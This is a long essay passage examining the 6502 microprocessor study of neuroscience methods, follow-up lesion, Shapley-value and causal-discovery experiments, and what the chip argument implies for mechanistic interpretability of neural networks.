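Rafael Yuste of Columbia University, who develops tools for recording from brains, told The Atlantic that this line of criticism is mistaken. He thinks the brain remains a mystery because neuroscientists know little about neural circuits, the level between single cells and behaviour. Until recently they lacked the tools to record whole circuits, and he compares working without them to watching television one pixel at a time. Krakauer replied that Yuste had only replaced "neuron" with "neural circuit" and kept the same mistake.

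Both men argued from principle, but the chip study bears on their dispute. Jonas and Kording had a complete recording of the chip's activity, and their analyses of it still didn't lead them to an adder. So complete recordings are not enough by themselves, though Yuste could still be right that neuroscientists need them, just as Jonas and Kording needed the netlist.

Anne Churchland, who studies decision-making at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told the magazine that she was thrilled to see the emphasis on carefully studied behaviour. She added that such work is hard because an animal may behave naturally only if the laboratory recreates features of its world that people don't notice.

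David Poeppel, one of Krakauer's co-authors, later used the chip example to argue against the neuroscientist György Buzsáki. Buzsáki recommends working "inside out", which means describing the brain's own activity first and then asking what behaviour it might correspond to. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (Poeppel and Adolfi, 2020) illustrates the difference with the barn owl. One researcher asks how the owl locates a sound. Another, working inside out, finds cells that receive signals along paths of steadily increasing length, and asks what they are for. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would have measured those paths so precisely without already suspecting that they were involved in locating sounds.

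They cite the chip study as a case where researchers had a full description of the hardware but could not work out its function. They conclude from it that getting from hardware to algorithm is "either impossible or extraordinarily difficult or subject to chance". The study doesn't come close to showing that it is impossible, because Jonas and Kording tried only a set of standard methods, once each, on recordings of idle games.

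The worm *C. elegans* is better evidence because it is an animal. Its complete wiring diagram has been available for decades. Poeppel and Adolfi quote the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon, who said in 2012 that the diagram had not materially improved anyone's understanding of the worm and had explained nothing by itself, although many researchers had built elegant experiments on it. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but it closely matches what Jonas and Kording said about the netlist.

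Poeppel and Adolfi don't claim that Buzsáki's approach fails in practice. Buzsáki has described in detail the sharp wave ripples of the hippocampus, brief bursts of activity that occur in nearly every mammal's brain. But when he explains what they might be for, he writes about recalling the past and predicting the future, ideas that came from psychology, not from the shape of the ripples.

### How much understanding to ask for

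Krakauer has also questioned whether a satisfying explanation in terms of neurons always exists. In a later podcast interview with Rutt, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, he uses the knee-jerk reflex as an example of a satisfying one. A doctor's hammer stretches a muscle, sensory fibres carry a signal to the spinal cord, and motor neurons there make the muscle contract. Anyone who sees this on a whiteboard understands why the leg kicks. Krakauer doubts that a similar diagram could ever explain how a person understands the word "justice". Neuroscientists may find out which parts of the brain this requires and still have to explain it in psychological terms.

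If he is right, someone who expects every behaviour to have an explanation like the one for the 6502 will sometimes look for one that doesn't exist. The methods in the chip study still failed, though, because the chip does have such an explanation and they didn't reveal it.

Jonas and Kording say that the description they wanted largely ignores individual transistors and focuses on modules such as registers, much as a neuroscientist might talk about the hippocampus rather than its separate cells. Engineers know where each module is on the chip and how its outputs depend on its inputs. Maps of the primate visual system look similar, but they divide the brain mainly by anatomy, specialists disagree about the borders, and nobody can say in general how an area's outputs depend on its inputs.

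The chip study still addresses only one level of understanding among several. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a person can understand chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. Similarly, a programmer who has read the 6502's manual knows what every instruction does and could write a game without having heard of a NAND gate. The programmer does understand the chip, but not by the study's standard, which requires explaining how circuit elements produce the computation. A doctor may need less understanding than either, since raising a patient's dopamine can be worth doing even if nobody knows why it works.

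### Lesions without locations

The chip study's strongest criticism is of lesion studies, but neuropsychologists have a defence of them that doesn't depend on locating functions in the brain. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021) give it in *From Action to Cognition*, an article about how the brain reuses old circuits for new purposes, though they don't mention the chip. In their view, the main contribution of lesion studies has been to separate mental functions from each other. If brain damage takes away one ability and spares another, the two must differ in at least one component, wherever that component is. Some researchers who did this work paid little attention to the exact site of the damage, or studied patients with widespread damage.

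Visual object agnosia is an example. People with this rare disorder can copy a drawing of an object accurately and tell two similar objects apart, but they can't name the object or say what it is for. They can often name it as soon as they touch it or hear a definition. This pattern of abilities alone is enough to conclude that they still see the shape and still know about the object, but can't connect the two by sight.

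The location is much less clear. About two thirds of these patients have damage in the lower back part of the left hemisphere, but most people with damage there never develop the disorder. In one patient with damage only on the left, neither side of the brain responded significantly to objects during a scan. The right side was intact and responded to faces, so the damage on the left had stopped it from responding to objects. Ptak and colleagues recommend combining lesions with brain imaging, since imaging has the opposite weakness and often picks out areas that a task doesn't require.

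This reading of lesions avoids the most obvious mistake in the chip study, but not every mistake. Suppose damage to one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and damage to another stops only Space Invaders. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and usually take it as strong evidence for two separate processes. On the chip, it would correctly show that the two games make different demands on the processor as they start. But it would be wrong to infer a separate process for each game, because the processor runs both with the same cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

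The defence works better with well-chosen tasks, such as two short programs that add in binary and in decimal. Damage to the binary adder would spoil both programs' sums, while some other damage would spoil only the decimal ones. An experimenter who saw only these results could correctly infer that decimal addition consists of binary addition plus something extra, without knowing where either circuit was.

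The experimenter would also have to rule out the possibility that the damage had only slowed the adder. The decimal correction comes after the binary sum, so on a real chip, a slower adder might spoil the decimal sums first. The experimenter could check by running the clock more slowly. If the decimal sums came out right again, the problem was speed and the correcting circuit was intact.

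## Later experiments on chips and small networks

Researchers usually find double dissociations by damaging one part at a time, which is also how the chip study made all its lesions. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested whether damaging every part of a system in turn, one at a time, can give a true picture of it. Their doubts came from the Donkey Kong transistor and the Sprague effect, which researchers first described in cats in the 1960s. In the Sprague effect, damage to one part of the brain disrupts an animal's behaviour, and further damage to another part restores it. An experimenter who stopped after the first lesion would conclude that the behaviour depends on the first part, although the animal can manage without it.

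### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag wanted a system in which they could damage any combination of parts, so they evolved a small neural network to play Space Invaders. The network's score measures how well it works, whereas in the chip study nobody was playing. A separate network reduces each screen to six numbers. The playing network receives the numbers for two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way the laser beams are moving. It has 19 nodes, including 12 inputs and six outputs (one for each possible action), and 51 connections. A program called NEAT evolved it by mutation and selection, changing which nodes were connected and how strongly, so the researchers didn't impose a design.

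The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. When the researchers shuffled its connection strengths, the average fell to 129, which shows that its particular wiring helps, even though it plays badly.

The researchers first silenced one node at a time by cutting all its connections. Silencing either of two input nodes lowered the score sharply, while silencing most other nodes, including one labelled node 0, made little difference. They then cut the connections one at a time, and cutting the connection from node 0 to itself lowered the score most. This is odd, because silencing node 0 had removed that connection along with its ten others, with little effect.

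Node 0 is the output for "no action". An input node labelled −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. In the intact network, the inhibition outweighs the excitation, and the player moves and shoots. Without the self-connection, node 0 becomes more active than the other outputs and the player freezes. If the researchers also cut the connection from node −4, nothing drives node 0 too high and the score recovers, as in the Sprague effect. Silencing node 0 cuts both connections at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that this design is clumsy, since evolution added a second connection to cancel the harmful input when it could simply have deleted that input.

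The researchers also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the nodes' activity. The lesions that changed the correlations most also tended to worsen the score most. A neuroscientist would normally take this agreement as support for both measures, but here it made the single lesions look more reliable than they were. Both measures came from the same single lesions, so neither could show what happens when two connections fail together.

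### Dividing the credit

To combine the results of many lesions, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group achieves among its members. Suppose all the parts of a network start out disabled and someone restores them one at a time, in some order. Each part gets credit for the change in the score when it comes back. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

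γᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of parts, S is the set of parts restored before part i in a given order, v(S) is the score when only those parts work, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

If two units, A and B, can each do a job worth 1 alone, the unit restored first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each unit has a Shapley value of one half. Single lesions give both units a credit of 0, because the undamaged unit still does the job.

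The table adds two other cases. The last is a simplified version of what happened at node 0, where A is the self-connection and B is the input from node −4.

| How the units work | Loss from damaging A, B alone | Shapley values of A, B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
| B does harm unless A blocks it | 1, 0 | ½, −½ | +1 |

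In the last row, single lesions reveal A but miss B completely. B's Shapley value is negative, which correctly marks it as harmful in some conditions. But the first two rows have the same Shapley values, even though in one the units are spares for each other and in the other the system works only with both. Single lesions distinguish these two cases, so a researcher would want results from both single and combined lesions.

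The interaction column fills part of this gap. It shows the value of A and B as a pair, minus A's value with B disabled and B's value with A disabled. A negative result means the units overlap, and a positive one means they do more together than separately. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated this for every pair of connections in their network and found the strongest positive interaction between the self-connection and the input from node −4.

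For the network as a whole, Shapley values ranked node 0 first and gave node −4 a negative value. Fakhar and Hilgetag traced both results to the same two connections and concluded that single lesions gave biased results. Calling them biased assumes that the Shapley value is the right measure of importance, and nobody had an independent list of the most important nodes to check it against. The intact network can work without node 0, but the Shapley value measures how much a node contributes on average across all the damaged versions of the network, including many with hardly any working parts.

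The method led the researchers to a mechanism they could then confirm by watching the nodes' activity, and this is the better evidence for the method. The mechanism explains the high value of the self-connection. It doesn't fully explain why node 0 itself comes first, since silencing the node also removes the harmful input.

Fakhar and Hilgetag say that Shapley values don't reveal what any part computes. They see calculating these values as a first step in deciding which parts to study more closely.

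### Could this work on the chip?

Each part can be either working or damaged, so N parts have 2^N possible combinations. For 19 nodes this is 524,288, but for 51 connections it is more than two quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore estimated the values from 1,000 random orders each for the nodes and the connections. These produced about 70,000 different combinations of lesions, and the network played 16 games with each. They found that larger samples gave consistent values, but warn that other systems may need more orders.

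The online course Neuro4ML suggests multi-element lesions as a possible improvement on the chip study. Sampling 1,000 orders in which to restore the 3,510 transistors would keep the number of runs manageable, at about 3.5 million per game. But at least 1,560 transistors are individually necessary for any of the games to start. If no combination of damage cancels out, a game can start only after the last of these is restored, and that transistor gets all the credit for that order. A thousand orders would therefore credit at most a thousand transistors and give hundreds of necessary ones a value of zero. With unlimited orders, the necessary transistors would all correctly get the same value, but this would not distinguish their different jobs.

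The network suits the method better because its score can fall gradually. For the chip, it would probably be better to leave most of the processor intact and damage two transistors at a time, which would find pairs that can stand in for each other. The 1,565 transistors that seemed harmless to damage form about 1.2 million pairs. One copy of the simulator would take between ten weeks and a year to test them all on one game, depending on whether each run stopped at the first pixel or finished the frame.

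### Learning which transistor affects which

Kording returned to the 6502 with Xinyue Wang in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022). In the chip study, Granger causality had indicated one false influence between regions and missed a real one. Wang and Kording looked at individual transistors instead, and asked whether a computer could learn to recognise influence from examples rather than follow a rule designed by people.

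The researchers needed examples with known answers. The netlist wasn't enough, because it shows which transistors are connected but not which one drives the other. They ran a game, disturbed one transistor, and compared the states of the others over the next half-cycle of the clock with their states in an undisturbed run. If another transistor's states differed at all, they recorded an effect. They skipped transistors whose activity duplicated another's and repeated the test on all the others in 320 successive stretches of the recording. Stopping after half a cycle excluded most indirect effects, which would otherwise have spread through the chip.

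In these experiments, the wiring map alone did not show which transistors a disturbance would affect. Disturbing transistor 134 at one moment affected no other transistor, although it is connected to others. Disturbing transistor 452, which is linked to the clock, affected a large part of the chip at half-cycle 960 but few or hardly any transistors at two earlier moments, even though the wiring was the same. Wang and Kording think the graphics chip, which acts on the processor from outside, may be part of the reason.

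They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, to estimate the probability that one transistor affected another from the recorded activity of both over 128 half-cycles. They trained it on recordings of half of the transistors, made while the chip ran Donkey Kong, and tested it on the other half, using periods of time not used in training.

Real effects are rare, which makes the results hard to score. In the first 128 half-cycles, about 300 pairs out of 36,000 were causal. A method that correctly flagged 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the rest would produce about 270 correct results and 1,785 false ones, so about 87 per cent of the pairs it flagged would be wrong.

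Average precision takes this into account. The method ranks all the pairs from most to least likely to be causal. Each real effect in the list then contributes a fraction, the share of pairs up to and including that one that are real, and the score is the average of these fractions. For example, if a list has two real effects, in first and fourth place, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, while random guessing on the 36,000 pairs would score about 0.008.

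| Game | Learned model | Granger causality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Pitfall | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Space Invaders | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The older methods score far above chance, but Granger causality does little or no better than plain correlation, which doesn't distinguish cause from effect. The learned model is much better than both, though still far from perfect. It also seems to use the order of events. When Wang and Kording shifted a recording so that the effect came before its cause, the model no longer classified the pair as causal.

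The comparison is a little unfair to Granger causality. Wang and Kording used a fast version that analyzes two transistors at a time, whereas the chip study's version also accounted for the other regions. A version that included more transistors at once might do better but would need far more computing. But the learned model was also given only two recordings at a time.

The results on Pitfall and Space Invaders are limited evidence that the model can handle new behaviour, which is how Wang and Kording interpret them. The model had never seen either game, but the tests covered only the first 768 half-cycles, about a third of a millisecond on a real Atari. The programs are probably still clearing memory then, so the processor may have been doing much the same work in all three games. Recordings from later in the games would be a harder test.

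The answers the model learned from also have gaps. Two transistors can each connect the same wire to ground. When both are on, switching off either one alone changes nothing, so the experiment records no effect for either at that moment. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same problem with single lesions, and a model trained on such answers will reproduce it.

### Where the learned method stops working

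Wang and Kording also tested their approach on simulated brain scans and simulated gene networks. On most of the brain simulations, the model scored around 0.9, while the competing methods, which this time included some that analyse whole networks, scored below 0.5. But on three simulations that behaved very differently from its training examples, it did no better than the older methods or only slightly better. On the gene networks, where it had few training examples, it scored between 0.04 and 0.06, compared with about 0.03 for chance. Even on the 6502, training on a single stretch of recording instead of hundreds cut its score to about 0.25.

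The method therefore needs many disturbances in the same kind of system, each with a known result. Wang and Kording acknowledge that neuroscience and medicine don't yet have such data, and hope that their results will encourage researchers to collect it. The method is of little use for studying a single system, because training the model requires disturbing most of the system's parts, and researchers who can do that hardly need a model to guess the effects. It is most useful where experimenters can disturb some members of a group, such as mice of the same strain, but can only record from others.

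A natural next test would be to train on the 6502 and then examine a different processor. At the time of the original study, Jonas told Communications of the ACM that he and Kording hoped to extend their analysis to much larger designs such as Berkeley's RISC-V.

Even a perfect map of influences would not show what the chip computes. An exclusive-or gate, which an adder uses to find the sum bit, outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, while a NAND gate outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. Both gates have two equally important inputs that affect one output, so a map of influences and a ranking of inputs by importance would be correct for both gates but would not distinguish them. The experiments behind the map could distinguish them if the researchers recorded what each disturbance did under each combination of inputs, but Wang and Kording reduced every result to a yes or a no.

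### Testing a method without knowing the answer

Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University, agrees with Jonas and Kording that researchers should test their tools. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), she recommends using artificial networks instead of a microprocessor because they work more like brains. Many neuroscientists already think of neurons as simple units that work in parallel, as the units in these networks do. Using networks would partly answer the objection that a brain is not a chip. It wouldn't test every method in the chip study, since most artificial networks have no natural rhythms to analyse, and most give exactly the same response every time.

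Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau later argued in *Cognitive Systems Research* for testing the methods used to understand neural systems. The abstract of their paper, *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, calls such testing "much-needed".

Nobody knows how a trained network works either, which is an obvious objection, but Lindsay considers it an advantage. A researcher who knows the answer may credit a method with a finding that came largely from that knowledge. Jonas and Kording had this kind of help because the recording of the clock was labelled. Tests with known answers also favour methods that find the simple explanations people already expect.

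Instead, Lindsay wants researchers to turn each result into a prediction and test it. She imagines a network that identifies handwritten digits in images with different kinds of visual noise. Suppose dimensionality reduction separates its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If this is really how the network works, removing the noise components should improve its accuracy. She would grade each method by how far it gets:

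1. It gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
2. It gives a result that suggests an idea but is too vague to act on.
3. It suggests a definite experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the idea.

She also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every outcome, including failures. Her article proposes this plan but doesn't report results from it.

When the scale is applied to the chip, an idea can earn a high grade for being right even if it explains little. The idea that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong would reach the third grade. It could be tested by running the damaged chip on more games, and it would fail as soon as another game needed the same transistor. The clock component would reach the top grade, because stopping the clock stops the processor, but Jonas and Kording considered it a very modest discovery.

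*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* proposes a more demanding test. Roughly, someone who claims to have reverse engineered a circuit should be able to name a small set of changes that would make it behave in a new way chosen by someone else. For example, if asked to make an adder subtract, an engineer could invert the bits of one number and set the first carry to 1. She could not work out those changes from a ranking of the adder's transistors or a map of their influences.

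Some work on artificial networks has already tested the older tools. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, Lindsay and her colleagues found units in an image-recognition network that responded only to certain objects. When they traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. The result is similar to that for the transistors tuned to brightness, but the network is much more like a visual cortex than a microprocessor is. Lindsay cites several other studies in which strong tuning had little relation to a network's performance, or was even associated with worse performance.

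Lesioning worked better in another experiment that The Transmitter describes. Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained a large network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units in the later layers harmed its recognition of either faces or objects, but not both, while damaging an early layer harmed both equally. They concluded that the network had developed separate parts for the two tasks. They then trained it to classify food. They expected no separate part for this task, because nobody had found one in the brain, but the network developed one. Other teams later found areas of the human brain that specialise in food.

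This result is more convincing than the Donkey Kong transistor result, because the researchers chose the tasks, measured how well the network did each, and damaged a network that had learned both in its own connections. The lesions show that recognising faces and recognising objects depend partly on different units, but not how either group of units recognises anything.

*The Giant Hippocampus*, an essay from July 2026, returns to the 6502 and argues that more data would not have saved the original study, because it lacked "a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles". Wang and Kording showed that more data of the right kind can greatly improve a map of influences without any such theory. But the essay seems to be right about identifying roles, as the small network that plays Space Invaders illustrates. Fakhar and Hilgetag could make sense of node 0 because they already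 knew that it was the output for "no action". Researchers don't have this kind of prior knowledge about most units in a large network or most cells in a brain.

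## The argument against explaining neural networks part by part

Jonas and Kording discuss artificial neural networks in one paragraph near the end of their paper. They mention two kinds of method that researchers were developing to explain these networks: letting a network paint images, and finding the input that makes a part of it respond most strongly. They grant that there had been progress on networks that classify images, but describe more complex systems as completely opaque. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their weights slightly to reduce the error. If the brain uses anything similar, they write, the difficulty of understanding networks may suggest that the brain is hard to understand too.

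This reasoning goes from networks to brains. The chip study also invites an argument that goes from the chip to networks:

1. Standard neuroscience methods did not produce a satisfying explanation of the 6502, which engineers fully understand.
2. Interpretability researchers use close relatives of these methods on neural networks.
3. So an orderly result from one of these methods is not yet evidence that anyone understands the network.

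The argument is against component-level reverse engineering, which explains a system by finding the role of each part and then putting the roles together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a leading approach in the field in similar terms, saying that researchers decompose a network into components and then try to identify what each one does.

Even if the argument is right, people may be able to understand neural networks, and these methods may already explain some of them. Suppose units look clearly tuned to a concept in nine out of ten cases where they represent it, and in six out of ten where they don't. A researcher who starts out 50 per cent confident that a unit represents the concept should be only 60 per cent confident after seeing clear tuning. The chip study shows that orderly results can accompany wrong interpretations, but we can't learn from one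 chip how often a unit in a neural network looks tuned to a concept when it doesn't represent it.

### Who cites the chip, and for what

Kording came close to this argument two years later in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and every intermediate result, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how the processing works. The methods in use at the time included measuring how sensitive the output is to changes, searching for inputs that fool the network, visualising its elements, and removing units. Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody familiar with these methods would say the methods provide a good understanding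 of AlexNet, which classifies images, AlphaGo, which plays Go, or the language model GPT-2.

They base this verdict on experience with networks and cite the chip study only near the end, where they suggest that scientists might start by trying to understand trained networks "in tight analogy with microprocessors". They therefore treat the chip mainly as an example to follow, a fully accessible system on which neuroscientists can practise. Their verdict dates from 2019, before most of the work on circuits and sparse autoencoders.

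Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers can know each part of a network exactly and still not understand the network. They compare the interpretability researcher to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell and the shape of every relevant molecule, and they cite Jonas and Kording's chip study as a "see also" in a footnote. They still defend mechanistic interpretability, because they believe networks that handle new inputs well contain explanations that researchers can extract.

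In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a well-known critique of interpretability methods, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers rely too much on intuition and striking pictures, and too little on claims that an experiment could disprove. They cite neither the radio nor the chip. Their evidence comes from neural networks, so it supports the third step more directly than anything on the 6502 does.

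Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a unit in a language network that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. Other researchers later found that removing this "sentiment neuron" hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos also ran their own experiment on units that respond selectively to one class of image. They penalised selectivity during training rather than removing such units from a finished network, which would have been trained with those units in place. The resulting networks largely managed without selectivity, and some performed better.

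That is good evidence that a network can classify images well without selective units. It is weaker evidence about what selective units do in an ordinary network, because training with the penalty may produce a different solution.

### Three pairs of related methods

The link between neuroscience and AI interpretability in the second step is real, and some researchers want a closer one. Leavitt and Morcos say that the practice of measuring a unit's selectivity came from neuroscience. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) also draws on the field, as its title shows. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using neuroscience methods to study the internals of AI systems, then applying mechanistic interpretability methods in neuroscience. They hope for a virtuous cycle, but this exchange could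 also spread any weakness that the methods share.

Three of the chip analyses have close relatives in interpretability:

| On the chip | On a neural network | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion: force a transistor on and see whether the game starts | Ablation: replace a unit's activity with zero or another value and measure the change in output | Researchers can choose the task, test many inputs and measure small changes |
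| Tuning curve: average activity at each brightness | The inputs that most activate a unit | A tuning curve covers the whole range of one chosen property; the top inputs show only the peak, but nobody has to choose a property first |
| Dimensionality reduction: six components for 3,510 transistors | Sparse autoencoder: a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time | The dictionary usually has more items than the network has units, so it expands the description before simplifying it |

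Ablation has an advantage over the chip lesions because its results can be graded, but those results still depend on how the researcher disables the unit. Suppose unit A always outputs 10, unit B outputs between 0 and 5 depending on the input, and a third unit outputs the amount by which their sum exceeds 10, which is B's value. If a researcher sets A to zero, the sum never exceeds 10 and B's information is lost. Setting A to its average, which is also 10, changes nothing. The first test makes A look essential to whatever B is doing, although A, like the power cord in a radio, carries no information about the input.

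The second pair is a looser match. Researchers can search a collection of images for those that activate a unit most, or they can construct an image through feature visualisation, starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to make the unit more active. Constructing an image partly solves the problem with the transistors tuned to brightness, which may have been responding to something that merely changed along with brightness. A dog's head in a photograph might only happen to accompany what the unit detects, but one appears in a constructed image because it made the unit more active.

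Feature visualisation looks for the input that activates a unit most, but that input can be quite unlike the ones the unit normally receives. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example about a unit that responds to random noise. Each noise image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's brightness varies randomly around grey with a standard deviation of 1. An image's distance from plain grey, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, is between 98 and 102 for nearly every noise image, because the 10,000 deviations are almost never all small. Yet plain grey is the most probable image, since each pixel is most likely to be near its average. If the unit's activity rises with an image's probability, feature visualisation will produce a grey square, and a researcher will probably not guess that the unit detects noise.

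Sparse autoencoders have more in common with the chip's dimensionality reduction than their size suggests. A typical one approximates a network's activity x on a given input as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a fixed baseline, each d is a pattern of activity from the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that pattern, which can't be negative. Training keeps the squared error small while making most of the strengths zero. The factorisation of the chip's activity had much the same form, but with only six patterns to describe everything the processor did.

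A large dictionary with few active items might suit the 6502 better. The chip carries out one instruction at a time, from several dozen kinds, so an autoencoder might find a pattern for each kind, whereas the six components captured little beyond the clock and the read-write signal. That would be a clear improvement, but even after finding the pattern for addition, a researcher would still have to explain how the chip adds two numbers.

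The three pairs don't cover the whole field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also describes an approach that starts with concepts the network might use and looks for components that correspond to them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes that researchers now often count probing as mechanistic, although the method is much older than the term. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present in that activity, but the network may never use it.

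### The defence from full access

In a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on circuits, compares his job with a neuroscientist's. He says he knows little about neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his own work is. He can record every unit in a network while it processes millions of images, without noise or fatigue. He also has the wiring diagram and the strength of every connection. Researchers on different continents can study exactly the same network and build on each other's findings, whereas biologists each study a different brain. For example, his colleagues all know unit 447 in a certain layer of the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector.

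Many image networks also have far fewer distinct units than total units, because units at different positions in the image share the same weights. Olah estimates that InceptionV1's early layers have about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. A small team could study all 1,000 individually.

The most impressive advantage is that researchers can intervene precisely. In one experiment Olah mentions, researchers disabled units in an image-generating network and made trees or windows disappear from its pictures. In another, researchers blinded a game-playing network to one kind of enemy while leaving its other abilities intact. This resembles finding a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs, but the network had learned to recognise that enemy in its weights.

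In a third experiment, Nick Cammarata and colleagues wrote a large part of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the original. This nearly meets the standard of replacing a part with a synthetic component. The replacement is also better evidence than a lookup table would be, because nobody could have written it by listing every possible image.

One could reply that the simulated chip offered almost all of this too. Jonas and Kording could record or alter any part of it, anyone can run the same simulation, and the chip also has repeated parts. Yet none of their analyses led them to the adder.

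Work on neural networks suggests the same caution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) agrees that researchers can measure, copy and manipulate language models in ways that are impossible with brains, but it calls interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework for them.

So full access doesn't produce an explanation by itself. But the chip study is a poor test of what people can do with full access, because Jonas and Kording deliberately used little of it. They kept to standard methods and ruled out custom code, as biologists must. A researcher who studies a neural network has no reason to accept these restrictions. The argument is therefore strongest against someone who runs one standard analysis and stops there, and much weaker against a team that uses the result to predict the effect of a new intervention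 and then tests that prediction.

### Theory and the choice of units

Jonas and Kording thought better theories were the most obvious thing that could have helped them, because a researcher who knows about adders can look for them. Defenders of interpretability similarly answer that researchers don't have to treat single neurons as the parts of a network and can instead look for patterns across many units.

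A network with two units shows why this matters. Suppose it represents two properties of an image, how curved the lines are (C) and how red the image is (R), as

A = C + R and B = C − R.

For an image with C = 2 and R = 1, the activities are A = 3 and B = 1. Unit A responds to both properties, so its tuning looks confusing. Setting A to zero changes both properties, to C = 0.5 and R = −0.5. But a researcher who knows the right combination of A and B can remove curvature alone by changing the activities to A = 1 and B = −1, which leaves R at 1. The network's apparent disorder comes from describing it one unit at a time.

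The chip has this problem as well. Nobody could learn much about a running total from one transistor in the accumulator, but its eight bits together make a number that goes up and down as the program adds and subtracts. Jonas and Kording recorded single transistors and larger groups of them, but never isolated the eight bits of one register. A researcher who chose the right eight wires would also need some theory to read them as a binary number.

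Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find the right units without anyone having to guess them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that the method has theoretical assumptions built in. It assumes that the network represents features as fixed patterns that add together, and that only a few are present at a time. One common design also assumes that weak features are rarely important, so it keeps only the k strongest and discards the rest. If the strengths are 9, 7, 4 and 0.5 and k is 3, the explanation omits the fourth feature even if that feature determines the network's answer.

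When the assumptions are right, such methods can work very well. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 units whose wiring confines its activity to six dimensions. The network is linear, so a method designed for linear systems can learn from recordings what those dimensions are and how the activity moves within them. Jonas and Kording also used a linear method, but on a processor that isn't linear. Linear methods suit the network better than the processor, but a neuroscientist or an interpretability researcher usually doesn't know in advance how well a method suits the system being studied.

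Researchers can also use theory to decide what else to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Researchers must also be able to make the network misrepresent the property by inserting the pattern from a different input.

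A transistor tuned to brightness passes only the first of these tests. If it represented brightness, copying its activity from a bright moment into a dark one should make the screen brighter. If it merely switched whenever the program wrote to the graphics chip, the copy would more likely disrupt the program. The three tests would have prevented the chip study's most tempting mistake. They would also have accepted a correct finding that made real progress, such as "these eight wires hold the number that the program is adding to".

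Leavitt and Morcos go further and ask for predictions that distinguish between different units of analysis. If the network relies on single units that respond to curves, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing those that respond most strongly should reduce it most. If the network relies on patterns spread over many units, removing such a pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing any one unit. In the example with A and B, the second prediction would hold, because the combination of A and B represents curvature.

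Researchers have yet to settle on the right unit for explaining a neural network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that causal and mechanistic methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than earlier work did. But it argues that a claim precise enough to guide repairs would need a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success, and that current methods have structural limitations that make these requirements hard to meet. If the features found in one analysis disappear or split in the next, a researcher can't explain the network by combining their roles.

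### A machine that nobody designed

Unlike a trained network, the 6502 was designed by engineers, and this difference affects the argument in both directions. The engineers worked in terms of registers, adders and gates, so a description of the chip in those terms certainly exists. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability to 2021. The definition compares the work to a programmer turning a binary, the instructions a machine runs, back into readable source code. But binaries normally come from source code that somebody wrote. Neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, and their weights come from training.

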